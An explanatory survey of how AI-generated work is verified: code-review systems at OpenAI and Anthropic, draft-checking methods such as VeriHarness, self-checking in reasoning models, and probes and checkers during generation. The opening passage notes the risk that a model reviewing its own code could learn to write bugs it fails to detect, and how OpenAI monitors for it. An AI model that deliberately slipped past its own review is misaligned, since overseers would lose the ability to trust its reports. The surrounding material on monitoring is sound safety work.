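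The catch rate was consistently lower on code written by Codex, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. A team that shortens reviews to save money may therefore see the largest drop in catch rate on model-written code. The true catch rates are probably lower than measured for both kinds of code, because the test included only problems that an AI reviewer had already noticed.

The same model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it could learn to write bugs that it does not detect. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful issues on model-written and human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues judge that the reviewer has remained similarly effective on both. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison does not directly capture bugs that the reviewer misses.

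By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. More than 80% of users' reactions to its comments were positive, although users can't react to problems it misses. Trębacz and colleagues consider overreliance a serious risk because a team may start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

### Anthropic's layers of review

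Anthropic uses several kinds of checks for Claude Code, its coding agent, because no single check catches everything. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes what happens to a change from the first test to its release.

Claude starts by running the tests and building the program. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds of test:

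- An end-to-end test follows a user's whole path through the software, such as adding an item to a cart and paying for it. It can fail even if every separate part passes its own tests.
- A property test checks a general rule on thousands of generated inputs. For example, encoding a file and then decoding it should return the original file.
- A differential test gives the old and new versions of a program the same inputs and compares the results.

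Property tests and differential tests depend less than ordinary unit tests on the cases that the code's author thought of. However, a property test can check the wrong rule, and a differential test will miss a bug that exists in both versions of the code.

Before anyone opens a pull request, a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh session, so it doesn't see how the first agent wrote the code. Fresh sessions alone brought no significant gain in the experiments on Korean texts and code, but here the review is combined with tests. Osmani reports that in Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files, a separate grader with a list of criteria raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. The gains were largest on the hardest problems.

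Once the pull request is open, automatic checks run the tests on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Several agents search for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the remaining findings by severity. A separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

Running several searches in parallel catches more bugs, and voting on the findings filters out false alarms. Suppose three agents each have a 50% chance of finding a bug. At least one will find it 87.5% of the time. If three other agents vote on the finding and each is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. The system will then report the bug 78% of the time and pass only about 10% of false findings. This example uses invented rates and treats the agents' mistakes as independent. In Anthropic's process the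 agents all run on Claude, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

Reading beyond the diff can also reveal older bugs. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduces a review product for customers, describes a pull request that changed the encryption code in the storage software TrueNAS. In code next to the change, the reviewer found an existing bug that was erasing stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised its data. A person who read only the changed lines would have had little reason to look there.

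A classifier assesses the risk of each change and decides whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code, including billing and the program that installs updates, always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author. It tracks the time people spend on reviews, as well as incidents and reverts (merged changes that the team later undoes). A rise in incidents or reverts would mean that the team had only moved the work from reviewing code to repairing it.

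Approved changes enter a queue, where the checks run again on the latest version of the code. This catches conflicts between changes that work separately but not together. Anthropic's employees then use new features before customers receive them. The team can turn off many features with a switch called a flag, or revert the change.

### Why fewer reverts don't prove that review worked

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, because faster development could easily have led to more faulty changes. But there was no comparison group, and several other things may have lowered the share of reverts:

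- Turning off a faulty feature with a flag removes the immediate need for a revert.
- The team sometimes repairs a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one.
- The models that write the code may have improved.
- If much of the growth came from small, safe changes, the share of reverts would fall even if review had no effect.

The number of reverts may also have risen. If a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 5% of them, it makes 50 reverts. If it merges twice as many changes and the revert rate falls by 40%, to 3%, it makes 60. To isolate the effect of review, the team could randomly assign similar changes to different review processes and count the faults that reach users.

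According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of Anthropic's process, the team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer. It keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score on these cases rises. This is more direct evidence about the reviewer than the number of reverts, but it covers only faults that someone eventually noticed. A team also needs test cases with correct code, because otherwise a reviewer could raise its score by flagging more of everything.

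### Reviews that keep going

A reviewer and an agent that fixes the reviewer's findings can keep working for a long time without a person. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes agents that make these fixes before the code's author returns. This reduces interruptions, but each fix is new code that may need another review.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. Even if each round had only a 20% chance of ending without a finding, 50 rounds in a row with findings would happen about once in 70,000 cases. A review could keep going because fixes introduce new bugs or because the reviewer keeps finding faults in old code. InfoQ also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated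 the change.

Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to reconsider the change. Anthropic's documentation also describes a separate label for bugs that a pull request did not introduce. This label lets an author postpone fixing an old bug without ignoring it.

Fixes can also damage working code. Imbue (2026) studied cases in which a model made code worse after a review and found that it had often changed more than the reviewer's findings required. In one test, Claude Opus had reorganised part of Ansible, a tool for managing computers, and its code scored 16 out of 17. The reviewer then reported a memory leak, a typo and some unused code. Imbue gave these findings to a Claude Sonnet model to fix, either with the reviewer's full reasoning (more than 6,000 characters) or as a summary of under 1,000 characters. The full version led to more unnecessary changes.

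On competition mathematics, by contrast, explanations helped the generator correct more wrong answers and turn fewer correct answers into wrong ones. Rethinking the whole solution can improve a mathematics answer, but a small software repair should leave most of the code unchanged. A system can keep the full explanation for the person who judges the finding and give the fixing agent a narrower instruction. It should also rerun the tests after every fix.

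A model from another company may find bugs that Claude misses. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes or versions of changes after Claude had reviewed them. In 45 cases it found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 of those at least one bug was serious. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so paddo had Claude check the findings before acting on them.

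These figures probably overstate the benefit of changing models. The 29 cases involved only about 10 changes, and 12 of the cases came from one pull request. Some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. A second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, but none was run for comparison. Still, the logs show that serious bugs remained in working software after one reviewer had approved it.

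### Checking reports against their sources

Reports and spreadsheets rarely come with tests, but a reviewer can often compare them with their source files. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to organise these comparisons. One model writes several drafts and then reviews them, without access to an answer key or a stronger model.

In their worked example, the task is to find a company's revenue for 2025 in its final financial report. Three drafts give these answers:

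| Source used | Amount | Currency |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of the report (two drafts) | 100 million | US dollars |
| Final version of the report (one draft) | 120 million | US dollars |

The right answer is 120 million euros. VeriHarness finds it in four steps:

1. One context, the disagreement resolver, looks for claims on which the drafts differ. It checks the version history, finds that the final report replaced the early one, and settles on 120 million.
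2. A separate context, the consensus challenger, looks for errors in claims that all the drafts share. It checks the information stored with the source and finds that the amounts are in euros.
3. A third context examines the evidence from both, chooses the best draft and writes a list of corrections.
4. The system applies the corrections and keeps a record of the evidence for each one.

A majority vote would return 100 million dollars, which has both the wrong amount and the wrong currency. Choosing the best draft would return 120 million dollars, which still has the wrong currency.

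To measure disagreement, Zhang and colleagues use entropy, which is zero when all the drafts agree and grows as their answers become more varied. If a share π(v) of the drafts gives the value v, the entropy is

H = −Σ π(v) × log π(v)

Two-thirds of the drafts give one amount and one-third give the other, so the entropy of the amount is about 0.64, using natural logarithms. All the drafts give the same wrong currency, so the entropy of the currency is zero.

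Drafts often shared the same error. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten drafts for each task in APEX-Agents, a set of banking, law and consulting tasks. When all ten drafts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When they differed, at least one draft was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%. Checking disagreements can therefore help a great deal, but checking only disagreements will miss many errors.

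### What access to files adds

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriHarness on five sets of long tasks that produce documents, spreadsheets or code. The table shows average scores. Every method except the single draft used the same ten drafts per task.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Finer scoring by a reviewer that only reads (LLM-as-a-Verifier) | 49.5 | 51.2 |
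| Reviewer with files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing a draft | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Reviewer with files and tools, with revision | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, with revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice of a draft | 62.7 | 63.1 |

When VeriHarness only chose among drafts, it scored 4.4 points higher than a single draft with Gemini and 4.1 points higher with Opus. A reviewer with the same files and tools, but without VeriHarness's procedure, gained about half as much from choosing. When VeriHarness also revised the draft, its gains over a single draft rose to 6.2 points with Gemini and 6.4 with Opus.

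That reviewer did about as well as the method that only read the drafts and scored them more finely. Files and tools are therefore of limited use unless the reviewer knows what to check. However, VeriHarness differed from that reviewer in its procedure and also in its use of "skills", a library of short instructions written by people about common errors, such as calculating a growth rate from the wrong years.

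The two kinds of check found different errors. With Opus and revision, the average score rose to 54.3 with the disagreement resolver alone, 52.6 with the consensus challenger alone, and 56.1 with both. Putting both jobs in one context lowered the score by 0.8 points, perhaps because the obvious disagreements drew attention away from claims that all the drafts agreed on.

Choosing a draft helped mainly when the drafts disagreed. On APEX-Agents tasks, VeriHarness's choice scored 6.1 points above the average draft when the drafts gave different answers, but only 0.6 points above it when all ten gave the same answer. When all the drafts agreed on a wrong answer, fixing it would usually require a correction that none of them contained.

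In the APEX-Agents tests, the challenger never rejected a claim that all ten drafts had right, but it missed many errors that the drafts shared. In about 70% of these misses, it checked an earlier result that was correct, while the mistake was in a later step. For example, a reviewer might confirm the revenue for two years but fail to notice that the growth rate uses the wrong year as its base.

Some of this skill can be learned from past failures. The researchers let Opus read failed tasks with the grader's comments and write new instructions for the reviewer. They then tested the instructions on other tasks from the same benchmarks. When Opus started from the instructions written by people, its new version added 6.8 points on APEX-Agents and 3.7 on a set of spreadsheet tasks. For both benchmarks, Opus instructed the reviewer not to treat a calculation as confirmed just because it matched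 the drafts.

The full method is expensive. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on about 26,000 drafts, or roughly $4 each, so ten drafts would cost about $40 before any review. The six-point gain over a single draft therefore partly reflects the use of much more computation. It is fairer to compare the method with others that used the same ten drafts, although review costs also differed. For a business report, a more accurate result may be worth the cost and delay, but few people would pay that much to check an ordinary chat reply.

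### Structured checking with and without Python

VeriHarness leaves open how much a reviewer gains from a better procedure and how much from running code. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, tested these separately on mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to review solutions in two directions:

- The forward review starts with the problem and checks whether each step follows from the previous ones.
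- The backward review starts with the final answer and checks whether everything it depends on is supported by the problem.

The backward review could help with Draft B of the tank problem, which gives 60 minutes. Refilling for 60 minutes at 8 litres a minute adds 480 litres. Draft B is right only if the tank was empty, which the problem does not support.

Each review begins with a plan that lists the claims to check. The model then checks them one at a time and can run Python up to three times. Finally, it judges the whole solution. To choose among several solutions, the system averages the two reviews' estimates of the probability that each solution is correct. When the generator revises solutions, the system accepts one only if it passes both reviews.

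The table shows how often each reviewer chose a solution with the right answer. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and Gaokao2023 contains problems from Chinese university entrance exams. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the solutions.

| Problems and number of solutions | Ordinary review | Structured review without Python | Structured review with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 32 | 70.6% | 73.2% | 73.8% |
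| MATH500, 64 | 72.6% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| MATH500, 128 | 72.4% | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| Gaokao2023, 32 | 52.2% | 52.0% | 54.5% |
| Gaokao2023, 64 | 51.4% | 54.5% | 55.1% |
| Gaokao2023, 128 | 51.9% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

With 128 solutions to choose from, structured review without Python added 5.0 points on MATH500 and 3.1 on Gaokao2023. Python added another 1.6 and 2.3 points. The structured review accounted for most of the gain on MATH500 at every number of solutions. The results on Gaokao2023 were less consistent, and with 32 solutions the whole gain came from Python. Some of these differences are very small, such as the 1.6 points on MATH500, which is eight problems.

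The change in procedure explains only part of the gain from structured review. The ordinary reviewer was the base model, while the structured one appears to have kept the benefit of special training even with Python turned off. Structured review also used more computation. The full system wrote an average of 8,349 tokens per review and took 323 seconds, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the base model. A version with the new procedure but no training improved on the base model by at most 2.6 points on Gaokao2023, so training probably explains a good part of the gain.

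The reviewer used Python sparingly, averaging 1.6 calls when its verdict was right and 1.3 when it was wrong. It made no calls in at least half of the cases with a wrong verdict. A calculation might have prevented some of those errors, but others may have involved reasoning that Python could not check. About 10% of all calls failed because of an error in the code.

The reviewer's feedback also helped the generator revise its solutions. On Gaokao2023, one round of feedback raised the generator's accuracy from about 37% to 75.6%, compared with 64.9% when the feedback came from the base model. The revisions corrected 40.3% of all solutions and introduced errors into 1.8% that had been correct. The reviewer may be better at these problems than the generator, so part of the improvement could come from feedback that effectively solves the problem again.

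Tools may matter more for questions of fact. On 150 questions that required combining facts from several sources, the trained reviewer, which could search the web, judged 66% of answers correctly, compared with 40% for the base model. The trained reviewer was not tested on these questions without search, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the evidence it found.

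## How models check themselves while reasoning

Many current models check their work before any reviewer sees it. Their reasoning traces contain recalculations, doubts that often begin with "Wait", and new attempts at the problem. Unlike a second pass, these checks happen without a request, and the model can act on them before it gives its final answer.

### How reinforcement learning encouraged checking

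*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers started with a base model, trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. The researchers did not score the quality of the reasoning or prompt the model to check its work.

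The model made 16 attempts at each question. The training procedure then calculated an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the right attempts have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one of these attempts was right because of a check, the model becomes more likely to write similar checks. But every part of an attempt has the same advantage, so training reinforces a check that changed nothing as much as one that found the decisive error.

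During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer, and it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often when it reconsidered its work. DeepSeek also trained smaller models, R1-Distill, on the output of a later version, so these models learned by imitation to check their work.

Reinforcement learning probably strengthened a habit that the base model already had. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the same base model wrote words such as "wait" and "verify" when it answered 500 competition problems. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found self-correction even earlier, during a model's initial training on text. However, according to *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), one study of a very large model reports that self-checking emerged during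 reinforcement learning, but that study does not report how often the base model checked itself.

The starting model also affects how much this training helps. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), the same procedure brought Qwen-2.5-3B to about 60% accuracy on a number puzzle, but Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, reached only 30%.

### How often reflection changes the answer

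In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers without help. Models trained to reason do better, at least in mathematics. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues studied eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of competition problems. They used a separate model to locate each candidate answer in a reasoning trace, and counted everything after the first candidate as reflection. People checked a sample of these candidates and judged 94% of them correctly identified.

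Reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The 2023 finding therefore does not hold for these models, which, without outside help, changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens. More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one.

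These shares understate how useful reflection is, because most first answers are already right and one trace can contain several reflections. In the human-checked sample, the average trace had about four candidate answers, and so about three reflections. If 1% of reflections corrected an answer, about 3% of traces would contain a correction.

Kang and colleagues also measured the effect of stopping reasoning early. A small model scanned Qwen3-8B's trace for candidate answers and ended the reasoning when one appeared. In a second version, a classifier first classified the question to determine whether reasoning would stop at the first candidate or the third.

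| Rule | Average accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 84.7% | – |
| Stop at the first candidate | 80.9% | 29.9% |
| Stop at the first or third, depending on the question | 81.8% | 24.5% |

Stopping at the first candidate answer raised the share of wrong answers from 15.3% to 19.1%, so further reasoning would have prevented about a fifth of those errors. Stopping early also reduced accuracy more on harder problems. With the classifier, accuracy fell by 5.0 points on AIME 2025 but by only 1.4 on MATH500, an easier set, where token use fell by 37.6%. Yet the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

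### Checks on intermediate steps

These figures leave out checks that a model makes before its first candidate answer. To cover the whole trace, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label each step in the traces of four models in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. Reflective steps, in which a model comments on its own reasoning, often made up close to a third of all steps or more. They included rethinks, which try a new approach, and rechecks, which verify an earlier result. Rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of the reflective steps in Qwen3-8B's traces.

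About 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. The other 5% to 15% still matter, because a long trace can contain many rechecks. The share that only confirms may depend on the problems and on how researchers select the examples. In a separate collection of 10,000 rechecks, mostly from older competition problems, about 30% found an error.

To test what rechecks contribute, Long and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the sentence that starts one. The system then inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. A selective version first looked up 30 similar rechecks from earlier traces and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of them had only confirmed a result. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of problems, with the tokens saved in brackets.

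| Model | No intervention | All rechecks suppressed | Selective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% (11.4%) | 81.4% (8.6%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% (11.0%) | 65.8% (7.8%) |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% (12.7%) | 83.5% (8.9%) |

Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the few rechecks that find errors do matter. Selective suppression changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction, which could be chance. When the inserted sentence was worded weakly, such as "No need to check", the model sometimes started the same check again.

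Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found a way to identify redundant checks that takes less computation. The models usually gave a lower probability to the first word of a check that only affirmed earlier work. Blocking the word "wait" whenever its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with nearly the same accuracy.

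### Why training on these traces still helps

Most reflection changes nothing, so removing it from training data might do little harm. Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected traces that led to right answers and cut them at each candidate answer from the first to the sixth. They kept the total amount of training text the same, so models trained on longer traces saw only about half as many questions.

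Models trained on reasoning traces cut off at the sixth candidate answer scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on traces cut off at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better reflection for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

Training models on examples of successful correction seems to matter little. Accuracy hardly changed when the share of training traces that contained a correction varied from 0% to 100%. After a wrong candidate answer, the next candidate was right only about 4% to 6% of the time, whatever the training data.

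Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. Some of the improvement in first answers may still come from self-checking, because a model can correct a step before it reaches its first answer.

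### When a weak self-check is enough

A self-check can raise accuracy even if it misses most errors. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified kind of reasoning. A problem takes n steps, and each step the model proposes is right with probability μ. The model then either accepts the step or deletes it and tries again from the same point. If it accepts a wrong step, the final answer will be wrong.

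Let r be the catch rate for wrong steps and f the false alarm rate for right ones. As with whole drafts, accepting a step multiplies the odds that it is right by (1−f)/(1−r). If q is the resulting probability, the final answer is right with probability qⁿ, compared with μⁿ without checking. Checking therefore helps whenever the model rejects wrong steps at a higher rate than right ones (r > f). Yu and colleagues state the same condition in terms of errors, requiring that the rates of accepting wrong steps and rejecting right ones add up to less than 1.

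The table applies this to a problem with ten steps, each right 90% of the time.

| Self-check | Wrong steps rejected | Right steps rejected | Right final answers | Average steps written to reach one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35% | 10 |
| Random | 30% | 30% | 35% | 14.3 |
| Weak | 40% | 20% | 45% | 12.8 |
| Strong | 90% | 20% | 87% | 13.7 |

The weak check misses 60% of the wrong steps and still raises accuracy by ten points. It has no break-even base rate here, because a false alarm only leads to another attempt.

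The theorem assumes that the model can retry as often as it needs to and that each retry is as likely to be right as the first attempt. In practice, a rejected step may be one that is hard for the model, so later attempts may be worse. Yu and colleagues show that the model must then reject fewer correct steps for checking to help. Their model also deletes rejected steps, while an ordinary reasoning trace keeps them. Mistakes left in the trace can make later attempts less accurate, as Cheng and colleagues found with wrong drafts.

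A model may also discover only later that a step was wrong. Returning to an earlier step helps on long problems if the model rejects more steps after a wrong step than when all earlier steps are correct, and if it makes enough attempts before going back. In the experiments, going back helped with Sudoku, where a wrong entry can break a visible rule, but not with multiplication.

Yu and colleagues ran these experiments on tiny models with 1 to 16 million parameters. Retrying rejected steps improved the larger models but did not reliably improve the smallest. Learning to judge steps also made the two smaller sizes more accurate at multiplication when checking was switched off, which fits the finding that reflective traces mainly improve first answers.

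After reinforcement learning, the models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones, so their checks were no better overall. When the number of attempts is limited, rejecting correct steps wastes attempts, so training favours lenient checks. This may be one reason why larger models so often confirm their first answers, though the experiments did not test it.

### Silent recovery from planted errors

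A model can give the correct final answer even when its reasoning ends with a wrong one. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one case, the error led to a total of $20 in the reasoning, but the model gave the correct final answer of $18.

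Three R1-Distill models recovered silently in this way in 55% to 78% of cases on school word problems and 41% to 59% on competition problems. On the word problems, they corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly far more often, in 42.7% of cases on word problems and 81.9% on competition problems. It recovered silently in another 20.1% of cases on word problems and 10.8% on competition problems.

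The models might have remembered the answers from training, but the pattern persisted on newly written problems. They might also have ignored the trace and solved the problem again. This is less likely, because silent recovery persisted when the researchers hid the question, but it is still possible, because a trace can repeat enough of the problem for the model to solve it.

Models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Without planted errors, they reached a right answer after 0% to 11% of their faulty traces, far less often than with planted errors. These recoveries made up at most 1.9% of all cases, but that figure is low partly because most traces were right. A planted error is usually in something the model can calculate correctly, while a natural error may come from a gap in its ability.

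Phan and colleagues then looked for signs of this recovery in the models' hidden states. They averaged the states while a model wrote a right answer after a corrupted reasoning trace, and subtracted the average for right answers after ordinary traces. The words closest to the resulting direction included "wait", "however" and "wrongly".

Adding this direction raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on word problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding it also improved the detection of errors in other solutions by about 5%. The benefit was much smaller on ordinary problems. Changes in accuracy on MATH500 ranged from −0.2 to +1.4 points. Two of the four models gained 3.3 points on AIME 2024, which is one problem out of 30, and the other two gained nothing.

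A simple classifier could distinguish the corrupted runs from the ordinary ones almost perfectly, even on a new set of problems. Every final answer in its training data was right, so this result doesn't show that it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Predicting correctness from hidden states

A more direct test is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, did this for each intermediate answer the model reached in a trace. They measured the probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

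The table shows how well probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B carried over from one set of problems to another.

| Trained on | School word problems | MATH (competition) | AIME (harder competition) | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between school problems and MATH, but the one trained on school problems was only slightly better than guessing on logic puzzles. The probes' probabilities transferred less well than their rankings. On AIME, probes trained on other problems were off by about 25 to 31 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for a probe trained on AIME. A developer who uses a probe to decide when a model should stop reasoning would therefore need to recalibrate it for each kind of task.

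Using a probe to decide when to stop reasoning works well within one kind of task. On MATH, stopping once the probe estimated that an answer was more than 85% likely to be right cut token use by 24% and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Kang and colleagues lost more accuracy for a similar saving, but their rule only detected that an answer had appeared, and some of their problems were harder.

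*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested transfer among 25 reasoning tasks. For both models, probes beat chance in 587 of 600 task pairings, but the average AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.71 for tasks of the same type and 0.62 to 0.65 for different types. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) similarly found that signals of mathematical errors carried over between topics but not between datasets.

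A model's hidden states can signal an error that its stated confidence barely reflects. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.95 for predicting errors from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.72 to 0.85 for four other models on new problems. Stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

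The warning did little to help correct errors. Using the probe to choose among 12 attempts by Qwen2.5-3B gave a right answer 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote and 88% for a perfect choice. One likely reason is that a probe can score well across many problems partly by detecting which ones are hard, which does not help in choosing among attempts at the same problem. Asking the model to revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking it to revise only the answers that the answer key marked wrong raised accuracy by just 1 point.

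Much of the signal that probes find in a model's hidden states may also be visible in its text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.81 with probes on two Qwen3 models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as its length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

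The researchers also had the models continue from many points in each wrong trace to find where a right answer became unreachable. In some traces, a single step ruined a solution that could have succeeded until then. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave 81% of these traces at least an even chance of being right. No single probe located that step better than a rule that guessed a late step based on the trace's length.

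## External checks during generation compared with checks at the end

A reasoning model's checks of its own work mostly confirm its earlier results. A separate program or a second model can also check each part of an answer as it appears, and interrupt the generator when a check fails. This avoids generating more text based on the error. But the checker has to work from an incomplete answer, and every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

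### Testing equations as the model writes them

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built a system that tests equations while a model solves a mathematics problem. The model runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The checker is an ordinary program on the main processor (CPU), so it does not slow the model down. It works as follows:

1. Whenever a new chunk of text arrives, the program looks for completed equations. It splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c.
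2. It skips definitions, which it recognises by a single symbol on one side, as in x = θ/A. It also skips equations whose two sides contain different variables, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, because these usually state a condition to solve.
3. It passes the remaining equations to SymPy, a program for algebra, which calculates both sides. If an equation contains variables, SymPy tries sample values for them.
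4. The model keeps writing during the test. Only a clear failure interrupts it. If SymPy cannot evaluate the equation or runs out of time, nothing happens.
5. After a failure, the system deletes everything that follows the faulty step but keeps the step itself. It then adds a short message, worded as the model's own reasoning, which begins with "Wait", gives the two values that disagree and proposes to redo the step.
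6. The model continues from there. The system intervenes at most three times per question.

For the false expansion of (x + 2)³ in the earlier example, the message would contain the values 27 and 21 but not the correct expansion, which the model would have to work out itself.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three open models on 2,700 easy and intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics. Each model attempted every problem five times with the checker and five times without it.

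| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 7% |

Each check took about 22 to 25 milliseconds, and interruptions deleted only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens on average. Nearly all the extra tokens came from the models redoing their work.

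To find out where the gains came from, the researchers ran the same detector on the finished answers from the runs without checks. Where it flagged an answer, accuracy was 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points higher with live correction, while accuracy on the rest did not change significantly. Because the checker adds no knowledge, the models gained most on problems they could already solve some of the time. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that it solved in one to three of four other attempts.

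Some flagged answers still had the right final result. The detector flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's unchecked answers, although only 37.6% of them were wrong. It flagged at most 72% of any model's wrong answers, so at least a quarter of all Qwen3-30B's answers must have been right despite a flag. Some of these probably contained real slips that the model later corrected. Others may have been false alarms, because the program tests each equation without its context. If a problem specifies that x is negative, then √(x²) = −x is correct, but a test at x = 3 gives 3 on the left and −3 on the right.

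The checker also misses every error that is not a false equation, such as a misread question or a bad strategy, so it would pass Draft B of the tank problem. Depending on the model, it found a fault in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, and correcting the fault during generation led to a right answer in 21% to 51% of those cases.

The experiment shows that the checker helps, but not that checking during generation works better than checking at the end. Elimelech and colleagues did not try sending the failed equations back to the model after it had finished, which might have corrected as many answers. They also did not test the message alone. Tsui found that adding "Wait" after an error was often enough to make a model correct it, so some of the gain may come from the prompt to reconsider, with the checker helping by putting that prompt in the right place.

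### Blocking invalid text in code and queries

Code and database queries follow strict rules, so a program can rule out some errors before the model writes them. This is called constrained decoding. At each position, the program works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to valid text. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

P′(t) = P(t) / (sum of P(u) over all u in A)

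Elimelech and colleagues describe several systems that check output during generation. PICARD (2021) parses an SQL database query as the model writes it and rejects tokens that would make it invalid. Monitor-Guided Decoding (2023) analyses a software project without running it and uses the result to restrict code completions. SymStep (2026) applies a similar idea to logical deductions, but the model has to write them in a fixed format.

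These checks prevent errors of form, so the system does not have to generate a whole query before rejecting it as invalid and starting again. They cannot verify that the query answers the question. A request for the average salary could still produce a valid query for the highest salary.

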